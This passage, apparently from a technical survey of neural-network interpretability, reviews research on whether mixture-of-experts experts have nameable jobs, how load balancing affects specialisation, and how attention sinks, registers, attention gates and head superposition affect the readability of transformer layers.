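Even if every expert neuron had one meaning, the layer would still add the experts' outputs. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested how readable each coordinate of this sum is. They trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models with nearly equal computation per token. A language model described each coordinate from passages where its value was high. The researchers then measured how much better this description fitted new passages for that coordinate than another coordinate's description did.

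The standard mixture-of-experts model scored 0.268, below the dense model's 0.375. It also predicted text much better, with a loss of 2.22 compared with 2.45, so the models differed in more than readability. Mankash and colleagues then built a version in which each expert can write only to a single coordinate that no other expert in the layer uses. This model scored 0.523, and its loss of 2.42 was slightly better than the dense model's. Routing therefore made the outputs more readable only when experts could not write to the same coordinate. The test measures the layer's outputs, not the neurons inside experts, so it is compatible with the results of Herbst and colleagues.

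Researchers can still trace much of a standard layer's output to particular experts. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum, they could split each dictionary entry's activation exactly into contributions from the eight active experts, plus a constant. In one layer, the expert with the largest router weight had 23% of the total weight on average, but the expert that contributed most to an active entry supplied 51% of the positive contributions. In all three layers, 85% to 93% of entries had only one or two experts that typically supplied at least a fifth of their activation.

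## Do whole experts have jobs a person can name?

Qwen3-30B-A3B has only 6,144 experts, though together they contain about 4.7 million neurons. If one sentence could describe each expert's job, a person could read all the descriptions in a few days. A useful description would have to predict when the router selects the expert and what the expert then adds to the residual stream.

Researchers have given four accounts of what experts do in ordinary models. Experts may carry out narrow tasks, or each may respond to a collection of unrelated features. A few experts may do most of the processing in every subject. Or the router may simply send inputs to the same experts when the model represents those inputs in similar ways. Some of these accounts conflict, but others only seem to because they rest on different measurements.

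### Labels from an expert's strongest effects

Herbst and colleagues think that experts carry out narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. To label an expert, they looked for text where it changes the residual stream a lot. The router's weight does not show this by itself, because a selected expert may output almost nothing. So they ranked tokens by

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert,$$

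the expert's weight times the length of its output. A language model read the 20 highest-ranked passages, along with the words that the expert made more likely at those points, and wrote a one-sentence label. The same model then used the label to tell ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were.

The team did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, though always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on this balanced test. Some of the jobs are very narrow. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE completes the rules of role-playing games.

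To test whether the labels also predict what experts do, the researchers wrote new sentences. Each has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time.

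The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so an expert unrelated to a sentence would be inactive about 87.5% of the time anyway. An expert also needs to do little more than be selected to rank among the top eight contributors. The useful evidence is that the router selected experts much more often for sentences that matched their labels.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts cover broad domains. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of that gap is expected, because finer categories generally raise this kind of measure. The low score with 10 clusters is more informative, because an expert that handled all of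 biology should differ clearly from the average even with categories that broad.

### Unrelated features in the same expert

The *RouterInterp* team started from the router's choices instead of the experts' strongest outputs. For each expert, they picked the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described the features, and the team sorted the descriptions into about 50 topic clusters. A pure specialist's features would all fall into one cluster. For 20 features spread at random over 50 clusters of equal size, the expected number of clusters is

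$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6.$$

The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices. The team uses the term superposed specialisation for an expert that specialises in many narrow, largely unrelated features. They suggest that this works, like superposition in neurons, because unrelated features rarely occur together and so rarely interfere.

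Real clusters differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance, so the experts may be closer to random than the comparison with 16.6 suggests. But the measure could also make experts look less coherent than they are. An expert that performs one grammatical operation on text about any topic would have features in many clusters, even though its job is easy to name. It is hard to see what single operation an expert would perform on both C directives and spices, but the team leaves open whether experts group inputs that need similar processing.

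They also tested descriptions of experts on more ordinary text. For each expert, a language model had to recognise the 15 passages out of 100 that contained tokens the router sent to that expert. The router never selected the expert in the other 85. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Basis for predicting the expert's use | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Description based on 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
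| Label made with Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The labels do much worse here than in the original test, but a large part of the drop comes from the different mix of passages. A label that accepts 80% of the expert's passages and wrongly accepts 20% of the others has an F1 score of 0.80 when half the passages belong to the expert, but only 0.55 when 15% do. The scoring here was also stricter, and the original test used passages where the expert was especially active.

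Even so, the conflict is real. If each expert had one narrow job, a good label should also predict its routine use, but for 19% of OLMoE's experts the label scored zero. A description of an expert's strongest effects can be accurate and still omit most of what the expert does. The longer descriptions are better but far from complete. In gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the passages that seemed to match them were false alarms.

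### The same experts in every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small "standing committee" of experts receives much of the routing weight regardless of subject. They ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine areas. For each area and layer, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weight, taking as many as the model runs per token. For each pair of areas, they then divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

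The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so a typical pair of areas shared seven or eight. Two random lists of eight from Qwen's 128 experts would share an average of about 0.5 experts. In the layers the team describes in detail, a committee of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the routing weight.

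This is surprising because developers train routers to spread tokens evenly across experts. The researchers probably found this because, by default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. If the questions end in a similar way, that token has much the same role in every subject. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fits this explanation. It would be near zero if all tokens together used the experts evenly, and 0.94 if every question used the same eight of 128 experts equally. The team measured 0.95 for Qwen. The committee may therefore be a group of experts that handle the end of a question, and other experts could still specialise by subject elsewhere in the text.

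The researchers also found that words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated committee members, while technical terms activated a changing mix of experts. This is compatible with committee members having narrow tasks, since text on every subject needs grammar. Membership is not very stable, though. When the researchers repeated the analysis on OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained.

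To test whether the committee matters, they suppressed its members one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the damage went beyond lost knowledge. But they did not suppress other heavily used experts for comparison, so we can't tell whether that would do the same damage.

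### Similar inputs, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing by the way the model arranges its hidden states, the activations that the router reads. An ordinary router multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get one score per expert. For two tokens $i$ and $j$, the scores therefore satisfy

$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert \le \lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert,$$

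where $\lVert P\rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If two hidden states are close, their scores must be close too, and the router will usually select similar experts.

This simple bound is loose because $P$ may stretch directions that real hidden states hardly use. So the researchers find the $r$ directions along which the data vary most, and let $\Pi_r$ be the operation that keeps only those directions. Their sharper bound is

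$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert \le \lVert P\Pi_r\rVert\,\lVert \Pi_r(h_i-h_j)\rVert + \lVert P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j)\rVert.$$

The last term covers all the other directions, and is small if the data vary little along them.

The bound ensures that similar states get similar scores, but it allows very different states to get similar scores too. Suppose a router scores one expert by the first coordinate of $h$ and another by minus that coordinate. The states $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ are far apart but get the same scores. In five real models, the team likewise found that similar states had similar scores, while different states could have either similar or different ones.

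An expert could still have a job a person can name. If the model represents "this text is Python code" as a direction, the router can have an expert whose row of $P$ points in that direction. The bound implies only that the router has no categories beyond those in the hidden states, so naming experts depends on understanding the hidden states. The features in *RouterInterp* are an attempt to do that.

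The team's experiments give more reason for doubt. The researchers ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths questions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. These sets overlapped by about 60% when two models answered the same question, and by roughly as much when one model answered two different questions. They overlapped much more when one model answered the same question twice. How a solution is written therefore seems to affect routing as much as which question it answers.

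We can't tell whether a 60% overlap is high without knowing how large the sets were. Two random halves of the experts would overlap by about one third, and two random selections of 80% would overlap by about two thirds. All the solutions were also about competition maths, so the result is evidence against experts for particular problems, but not against an expert for algebra or for LaTeX brackets.

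Routing can also change when a model starts to write. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts while the model read them, but expert use diverged as it answered the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that late layers prepare the start of the reply while the model is still reading, and that this start is similar for many prompts. This could also contribute to the standing committee.

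The kind of input matters too. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text. Activations for text tokens were grouped mainly by part of speech, while those for pieces of images were grouped by domain, such as medicine or satellite photography. The team could even name experts without running the model, by multiplying an expert's row of router weights by the matrix that normally turns activations into word scores. If at least nine of the ten highest-scoring words were about medicine, they called the expert a medical expert.

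In one layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, they found 23 medical, 44 mathematical and 34 remote-sensing experts this way. Inputs from the matching datasets generally used these experts most, although the match was weaker for mathematical text. The method works because the router is linear, so its weights lie in the same space as the hidden states. But a medical expert may respond to other things, and ten words are unlikely to reveal them all.

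### How load balancing scatters a topic

Experts might have broader jobs if training allowed it. The effect of the load-balancing loss, $\alpha N\sum_i f_iP_i$, depends on which tokens developers count together. Suppose there are four topics and four experts, and each token goes to one expert. The router confidently sends each topic to its own expert. If a batch contains equal amounts of all four topics, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4 and the loss is $\alpha$, the same as if each topic were spread evenly over the experts. If the batch contains a single document on one topic, the same router has a loss of $4\alpha$, which it can reduce to $\alpha$ only by spreading the document's tokens evenly over all four experts.

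Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe how balancing affects the router. They write each hidden state as $h_i=\mu+\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all the tokens in the batch and $\xi_i$ is particular to one. The router's scores are then $P\mu+P\xi_i$. Unless $P\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score, it pushes every token towards the same experts. Balancing therefore trains the router to ignore $\mu$. In a batch from one document, $\mu$ presumably includes the topic, so the router would learn to ignore the information that would let an expert specialize in that topic.

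Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, tested how batch size affects expert specialisation. They used data with obvious categories, Wikipedia articles in eight languages, each with its own script. Their small models have 32 experts and use four per token. They measured specialisation by purity, which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts.

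The team compared 98 configurations, using four balancing methods and balancing over 1 to 64 sequences of text. When they balanced over one sequence, experts could specialise only if some got far fewer tokens than others. Balancing over more sequences let experts specialise and still be used evenly. The number of sequences mattered much more than the choice of method. In models with 9.6 billion weights, balancing over 64 sequences instead of four also improved predictions, especially on specialised text such as mathematics, while experts were used just as evenly.

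Predictions were best when only about half the tokens, the ones most characteristic of a language, had to go to experts for that language. When the researchers forced every token to do so, predictions were worse than with a learned router. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages, so experts that handle them across languages are useful. A model that predicts text well may therefore always need some experts that no topic label fits.

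### Making experts smaller

If there are more features than experts, some experts must handle several features. One remedy is to add experts until each can be very narrow. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer 262,144 experts. Storing them separately would take an enormous number of weights, so Monet builds each expert by pairing one of 512 parts of one kind with one of 512 parts of another, which gives $512^2=262{,}144$ pairs. The number of weights grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

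This adds far more choices for the router than it adds independent weights. Two experts that share a part can't change separately, which limits how specialised each can become. The team still reports that it could remove knowledge of a domain or a programming language with little harm to the model's other abilities. In the forum post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, a developer building on Monet describes readable experts as a bet that may fail.

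Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reduce each expert to a single neuron that reads one direction of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function and writes along one direction. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 such experts. The router represents the token and all the experts as directions in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest to the token. A person can therefore look up which experts are near each other more directly than with an ordinary router.

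The researchers' own count doesn't support their claim that these experts are monosemantic by construction. They checked which ten words each of the 8,192 experts promotes most strongly. About 15% were clear specialists, with words such as "before, after, prior, earlier". Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12% collected very common tokens and leftovers. The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic. An expert with one output direction can push the prediction only one way, but that direction can promote unrelated words, and many different inputs can activate the expert.

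For the clear specialists, the labels predicted the effects of interventions. Steering the router towards an expert for time words made such words more than four times as likely on the median prompt. Rewriting the output of a geographical expert cut the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts but did not change it on control prompts. Blocking experts lowered the probability of time words by 34% and of place names by 23%, but blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

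Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control. The router uses only a few of the 1,024 experts in a layer at once, so a random expert is almost always inactive already. Blocking other active experts would be a better control. Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router, so the special router isn't necessary for controlling experts, though it makes them easier to find. The models have only about 80 million weights.

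Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also uses single-neuron experts, but removes the nonlinear function. A gating network selects eight neurons from a very large pool and gives each a weight $g_i$. The layer's output for an input $z$ is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{selected}} g_i\,w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot z),$$

which is a linear function of $z$ once we know the weights. The full layer adds up several such sums. Removing the nonlinearity improved predictions. In models with 1.2 billion weights, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 18.2 without it and between 20.6 and 21.1 with it. With the same training compute, Schug's models also did at least about as well as dense and ordinary mixture-of-experts models.

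Here, a person can name the selected combination of neurons rather than any single neuron. If the same neurons always appear together with the same weights, only their combined effect matters, and training doesn't push each neuron toward a meaning of its own. Schug therefore compares combinations. In a small model trained on children's stories, the combination for "dog" was close to those for other animals, and the combination for a character's name was close to those for other names. But the combinations closest to the one for "wore" had no clear connection to it. These comparisons let a person find similar cases and guess what they have in common, but they don't describe what each combination computes.

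MoE-X keeps larger experts but limits activity inside them. Yang et al. can treat its layers as wide MLPs because the experts' matrices fit together into larger ones. For two experts, with the constant terms left out,

$$g_1W_1^{\text{out}}\sigma(W_1^{\text{in}}x)+g_2W_2^{\text{out}}\sigma(W_2^{\text{in}}x)
=\begin{bmatrix}W_1^{\text{out}} & W_2^{\text{out}}\end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix}g_1\sigma(W_1^{\text{in}}x)\\ g_2\sigma(W_2^{\text{in}}x)\end{bmatrix}.$$

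If the router doesn't select an expert, that expert's $g$ is zero, and so are all its entries in the long list on the right. MoE-X performed about as well as dense models on chess and language tasks. Its experts are mainly a way to get a wide, sparse layer without much computation, and a person would still describe individual neurons rather than whole experts.

### Keeping a document's tokens together

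EMO tries to give groups of experts broad, recognisable subjects without adding any experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, start from the assumption that tokens in the same document usually belong to the same domain. During training, they do the following for each document:

1. Choose a pool size $d$ at random, anywhere from the number of experts a token uses to the total number of routed experts.
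2. Average the router's probabilities over all the tokens in the document, and put the $d$ experts with the highest averages in the pool.
3. Let each token select its experts only from this pool.

With 128 experts, a token could select any of about 1.4 trillion sets of eight. Restricting the choice to a pool of 32 leaves about 10.5 million. The pool size is random, which prepares the model to work with groups of different sizes. Balancing expert use within a single document would conflict with restricting that document to a pool, so the team balances over many documents at once. The documents don't need subject labels.

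The researchers trained EMO and an ordinary model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. Each has 14 billion weights and uses about one billion per token. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about one percentage point of accuracy on subject tests, while the ordinary model lost about ten. With an eighth left, EMO lost about three points and the ordinary model about 15.

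The groups also had more recognisable subjects. When the team clustered tokens by their routing, a language model described EMO's clusters with labels such as "health, medical & wellness" and "news reporting", and the ordinary model's clusters with labels such as prepositions and definite articles. The ordinary model apparently balanced over many documents too, so wider balancing may allow experts to specialise by topic without being enough to cause it.

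The team describes EMO's overall performance as equal to the ordinary model's, but EMO may be slightly worse. It scored higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%), but lower on a set of tasks where the model writes its answer (57.9% against 59.7%) and on school maths problems (12.0% against 13.9%). The names also apply to groups of experts and clusters of tokens, not to single experts. If we know which 32 experts handle mathematics, we know where to look, but we still have to work out what each of them computes.

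## What happens when attention gets its own gates and spare slots?

A router can leave an expert out of the computation, but an ordinary attention head has no mechanism for turning off. Its softmax weights must add up to one, so it always outputs a weighted average of the values at the available positions. For example, a head that attends to opening quotation marks still averages the values at other positions when the text contains no such marks.

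Trained models often put the weight on a token whose value is close to zero, so the average is also close to zero. A token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. In language models it is usually the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in an ordinary model with 15 billion weights, and 83% in one layer. People often read attention maps, which show these weights as a grid, to see which words a head uses, but in a model like this much of the map shows only that heads are idle.

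### How a head does nothing

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a strong sink with a negligible output must have a small value. Suppose a head gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, no value is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$. The length of the sink's value is then at most

$$\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

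With 99% of the attention on the sink, $V=10$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is about 0.2.

They also trained a small network to cancel some inputs and leave others unchanged. Its attention head put 99.3% of its attention on the sink for inputs it should leave unchanged, compared with 1.2% for inputs it should cancel. The sink's value had a length of 0.06, while ordinary values had an average length of 7.9. Setting the sink's value to zero made no difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value raised the squared error from 0.02 to 0.50.

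A sink's value vector can also have ordinary length, in which case the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting, and found both kinds of sink in the same image model. The two look alike on an attention map, so a person has to check the value vectors to tell them apart.

The softmax makes sinks useful but probably not inevitable. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained language models with seven billion weights and measured how common sinks were. When they stopped counting prediction errors at the first thousand or so positions of each text, the measure fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and the model predicted text just as well. They think heads use sinks mainly to ignore distant words when nearby ones are enough.

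Sink tokens must also be distinguishable from other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in the residual stream are enormous at sink tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 entries were this large on a short text, and the biggest was about 10,000 times the median. The normalisation before each attention block then shrinks all the other entries at that position to almost nothing, so the heads receive nearly the same vector from a sink token regardless of the text.

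These entries hold no information about the text, but the model depends on them. Setting the four entries to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their average values had almost no effect. They act like constants that are stored in a token because the model had no other place for them.

### Spare slots in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each one as a token. It also has a class token, which summarizes the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2.4% of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a large image model, had unusually long vectors. These tokens were mostly in uniform background areas and showed up as bright spots on attention maps.

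These tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch. A linear classifier identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token but only 22.8% from an outlier. But outliers were much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, classifiers reached 79.1% accuracy with a single outlier token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

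To fix this, they added four learned tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and are discarded by the model at the end. This increased computation by less than 2%. The outliers disappeared from the patches, the registers took over their role, and the attention maps looked much smoother. Using DINOv2 with registers, an algorithm that finds objects without labels located them correctly in 55.4% of images, up from 35.3% without registers. With OpenCLIP, registers also removed the outliers, but the algorithm's score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

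Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed that a trained model can use a spare slot without further training. In OpenCLIP, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. They then added a blank token, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set the neuron to zero on all other tokens. The outliers moved to the new token. When they zeroed the neurons without adding a token, accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model needed the outliers somewhere.

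The same team tested whether attention maps outlined objects correctly by dividing each map into foreground and background and comparing it with a human-labelled outline. The table shows their results for DINOv2, along with results from the object-finding test on one dataset. Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area. All figures are percentages.

| Registers | Objects located | Overlap with outline | Pixels classified correctly |
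|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| Trained | 56.2 | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| Added afterwards, untrained | 53.8 | 38.9 | 87.6 |

Trained registers greatly improved object finding but made the overlap worse, even though the maps looked cleaner. The model with trained registers came from a separate training run, which may explain some of the difference. Neither test measures whether a map helps a person understand the model's decision, since a map could outline a dog perfectly even if the model identified the dog from the grass behind it.

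The classifiers found information about the whole image in registers, but the models' accuracy at classifying images hardly depended on it. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's activations, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images, the accuracy of the four models they tested changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Finding information in a register therefore doesn't show that the model stores it there for later use.

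The neurons behind the outliers are hard to describe for a similar reason. Their function is to create a place for storage, and Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody could discover this by looking for image features that make them fire. An automated method would probably describe them as detectors of plain backgrounds, which roughly captures when they fire but not their function.

### Learned constants for each head

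If a model uses sinks to store constants, designers can provide the constants directly. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, both learned and the same for every text. With $s_j$ as the score of token $j$ and $s'$ as the score of the extra key, the head's output is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j+e^{s'}v'}{\sum_j e^{s_j}+e^{s'}}.$$

A head can now do nothing by making $s'$ large and $v'$ small. The smallest GPT-2 would need only about 18,000 extra weights for this. The team found that GPT-2 performed as well as before and no longer developed massive activations. For comparison, they tried adding an extra token at the start of the text, but this did not prevent massive activations. The team suggests that the new design could make attention maps easier to interpret, but they did not test this.

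Later results were less encouraging. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) confirms that the learned constants shrink massive activations in GPT-2, but reports that attention stays concentrated on the first token. In a LLaMA model with a billion weights, the same change did not shrink the activations. One reason may be that different designs produce sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sinks to a particular set of components, and notes that other models lacking one or another of these components still have sinks.

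A simpler version adds a learned score to each head's softmax, with no value attached. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a sink term. So a model may use a spare slot and still keep its first-token sink.

### A gate after attention

Qiu and colleagues let heads turn their output down directly. If $y_i$ is a head's output at position $i$ and $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream there, the gated output is

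$$y'_i = y_i\odot\sigma(W_g x_i),$$

where $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of 2 with a gate of 0.05 becomes 0.1. The head can attend to anything it likes and still contribute almost nothing.

They compared more than 30 variants. The table covers some of those they trained on 400 billion tokens of text, in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights.

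| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gates on the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

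Every gate in the table improved predictions, but only two nearly removed the sink. In both, each head has its own gate, which depends on the current token and can close almost completely. Gates on the values depend on the earlier tokens, so they can't turn a head off for one query and leave it on for another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models and concluded that sinks are a learned substitute for gates. Gates that responded to the current state of the residual stream cut their measure of sinks from 46.0% to 4.5%, while fixed gates only cut it to about 42%.

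The extra weights alone do not explain the better predictions. The most detailed gate added 201 million weights. When Qiu and colleagues instead used that many weights to add 16 query heads per layer, perplexity fell only to 5.953. Adding four experts, with 400 million weights, lowered it only to 5.964. One gate per head did better than either with 1.6 million. Qiu and colleagues did not report how much attention the first token received in the models with more heads or experts. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues raised the number of heads from 8 to 32, sinks became slightly more common, so more heads probably would not have removed them.

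### Are gated heads easier to understand?

The attention maps are cleaner, but they now leave out part of what each head does. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token usually shows that a head is idle. A gated head could put 90% of its attention on a name and still add little to the output, because its gate is almost shut. Someone who looked only at the map would wrongly conclude that the name matters, so the gate has to be read along with the map.

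Monitoring is much easier with one gate per head, because each head has one number to check at each position instead of 128. The more detailed version, with 128, predicts text slightly better and leaves a little less attention on the first token, but someone who wants to monitor the model might reasonably prefer the simpler gate. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* uses gates to estimate which heads are active, much as a router's choices show which experts are active. It warns that other tokens may still absorb unneeded attention in a gated model, and recommends looking for tokens with high attention and short value vectors.

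Removing one kind of sink can also create another. Fesser and colleagues trained image models with and without gates, and counted a head as a sink if at least 90% of positions gave half or more of their attention to the same token. Gating reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80, so attention was more concentrated overall. Accuracy hardly changed. These figures come from one training run of each model.

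The team then added a separate channel that computes a summary of the whole image and sends it to every patch, and penalised attention heads for adding the same vector everywhere. When the model also had gates, the number of broadcasting sinks was 0.53. The channel gives shared information an obvious location, which might make it easier to trace. But in a two-layer toy model, attention kept broadcasting when the channel was available without the penalty.

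Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared the outputs of attention before and after the gate in a language model with a billion weights. Before the gate, a few patterns of variation across positions dominated, and the strongest often matched the pattern of attention to sinks. The gate weakened these patterns more than others, even after the researchers adjusted for overall size. The gated outputs varied in more independent ways, so they may carry more useful information, but they also give a person more to explain.

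Alibaba already uses this kind of gate in Qwen3-Next, so it matters in practice whether the gate helps people understand models. These studies measured sinks, activation sizes, accuracy and the geometry of the outputs. None of them tested whether gates make heads easier for people or automated tools to explain, or whether they make circuits smaller. Draye and colleagues did find smaller circuits after adding gates to individual links between tokens, but they also trained the model to close as many gates as possible.

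### When several heads share a rule

Attention sinks make idle heads hard to recognise. Active heads can also be hard to interpret, because a layer can combine heads to carry out more rules than it has heads. This is called attention head superposition.

Researchers study it with skip trigrams, which are rules about two tokens that need not be adjacent. Suppose that after an earlier A, B should lead to D and C should lead to E. A head that gives A all its attention in both cases copies the same value both times, so it can't produce D in one case and E in the other. Two heads can handle both rules by attending to A in different cases, and they can also handle a third rule, in which X leads to F. The numbers in this made-up example are what each head adds to the scores of the possible next tokens.

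| Current token | Active heads | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | First | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| C | Second | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| X | Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The third rule works because the heads' contributions to D and E cancel out, while their weaker contributions to F add up. Neither head produces F on its own. Someone who studied the heads separately would find the first two rules but miss the third.

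In 2023, researchers studying toy models designed a gated attention block to separate the rules that attention layers learn. They first trained a single attention layer with four heads on five rules, in which an earlier 0 followed by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 should lead to 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10. They counted a rule as belonging to one head if the layer still got it right when they removed any combination of the other heads. Four of the rules passed this test, but the rule that 0 and then 4 lead to 9 needed all four heads.

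They then trained a replacement layer to reproduce the original layer's outputs. It has eight heads, and each head has a gate on every link between two positions. For a link from position $i$ to position $j$, the gate is

$$G_{ij}=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;a_i\cdot b_j)\bigr),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are short vectors that the head computes from the residual stream. The gate multiplies the ordinary attention weight after the softmax, so a head can ignore every token without needing a sink.

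A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates on the same link. For gates $g_1,\dots,g_8$ on one link, it is proportional to

$$\Bigl(\sum_h g_h^{0.6}\Bigr)^{1/0.6}.$$

One fully open gate adds 1 to the penalty, while two half-open gates add about 1.59, so the penalty is lower when a single head handles the link. The researchers also fixed the scale of the value and output weights. Otherwise, training could have avoided the penalty by making the gates tiny and the outputs large.

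In the new layer, each of the five rules belonged to a single head. Removing the other seven heads no longer broke the rule that had previously needed four heads. The method also worked on the other trained models tested, and on models with weights set by hand to share rules between heads.

The result doesn't show which change was responsible, because the replacement had more heads, gates and a penalty all at once:

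- **Extra heads** provide room for each rule to have its own. If a head can handle only one of these rules, four heads can't keep five rules apart. But the team doubled the number of heads in every experiment, so they did not test gates and a penalty without extra heads. They also did not report an eight-head layer without gates, which might have separated the rules by itself.
- **Gates** let a head switch off a link completely. They also give the penalty something to act on, because each head's ordinary attention weights must still add up to one. The team did not test gates without the penalty, and nothing about a gate alone requires heads to stop sharing a rule.
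- **The penalty** is the only part that directly favours one head per link. It seems the most likely cause of the clean division, but the team did not try applying it in some other way, without gates.

Training the layer to imitate another one might also matter, since the original layer learned from the task itself. An experiment could separate most of these effects by comparing versions with four or eight heads, with or without gates, and, if gated, with or without a penalty.

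The replacement shows which five rules the original layer follows, but not how that layer's four heads combine to follow the fourth rule. It would therefore be safer to run the replacement in the model than to use it only as an explanation of the original layer. The researchers also accepted a reader's objection that the method can't separate rules shared across layers. It remains unclear how well the method would work on the less tidy combinations in real language models.

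### One extra number per head

Adding a very small degree of freedom in the right place can also shorten a circuit. Induction normally takes two attention layers. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the model predicts "Lovelace". A head in an earlier layer records the previous token at each position. A head in a later layer then attends to the position whose previous token was "Ada" and copies the token there.

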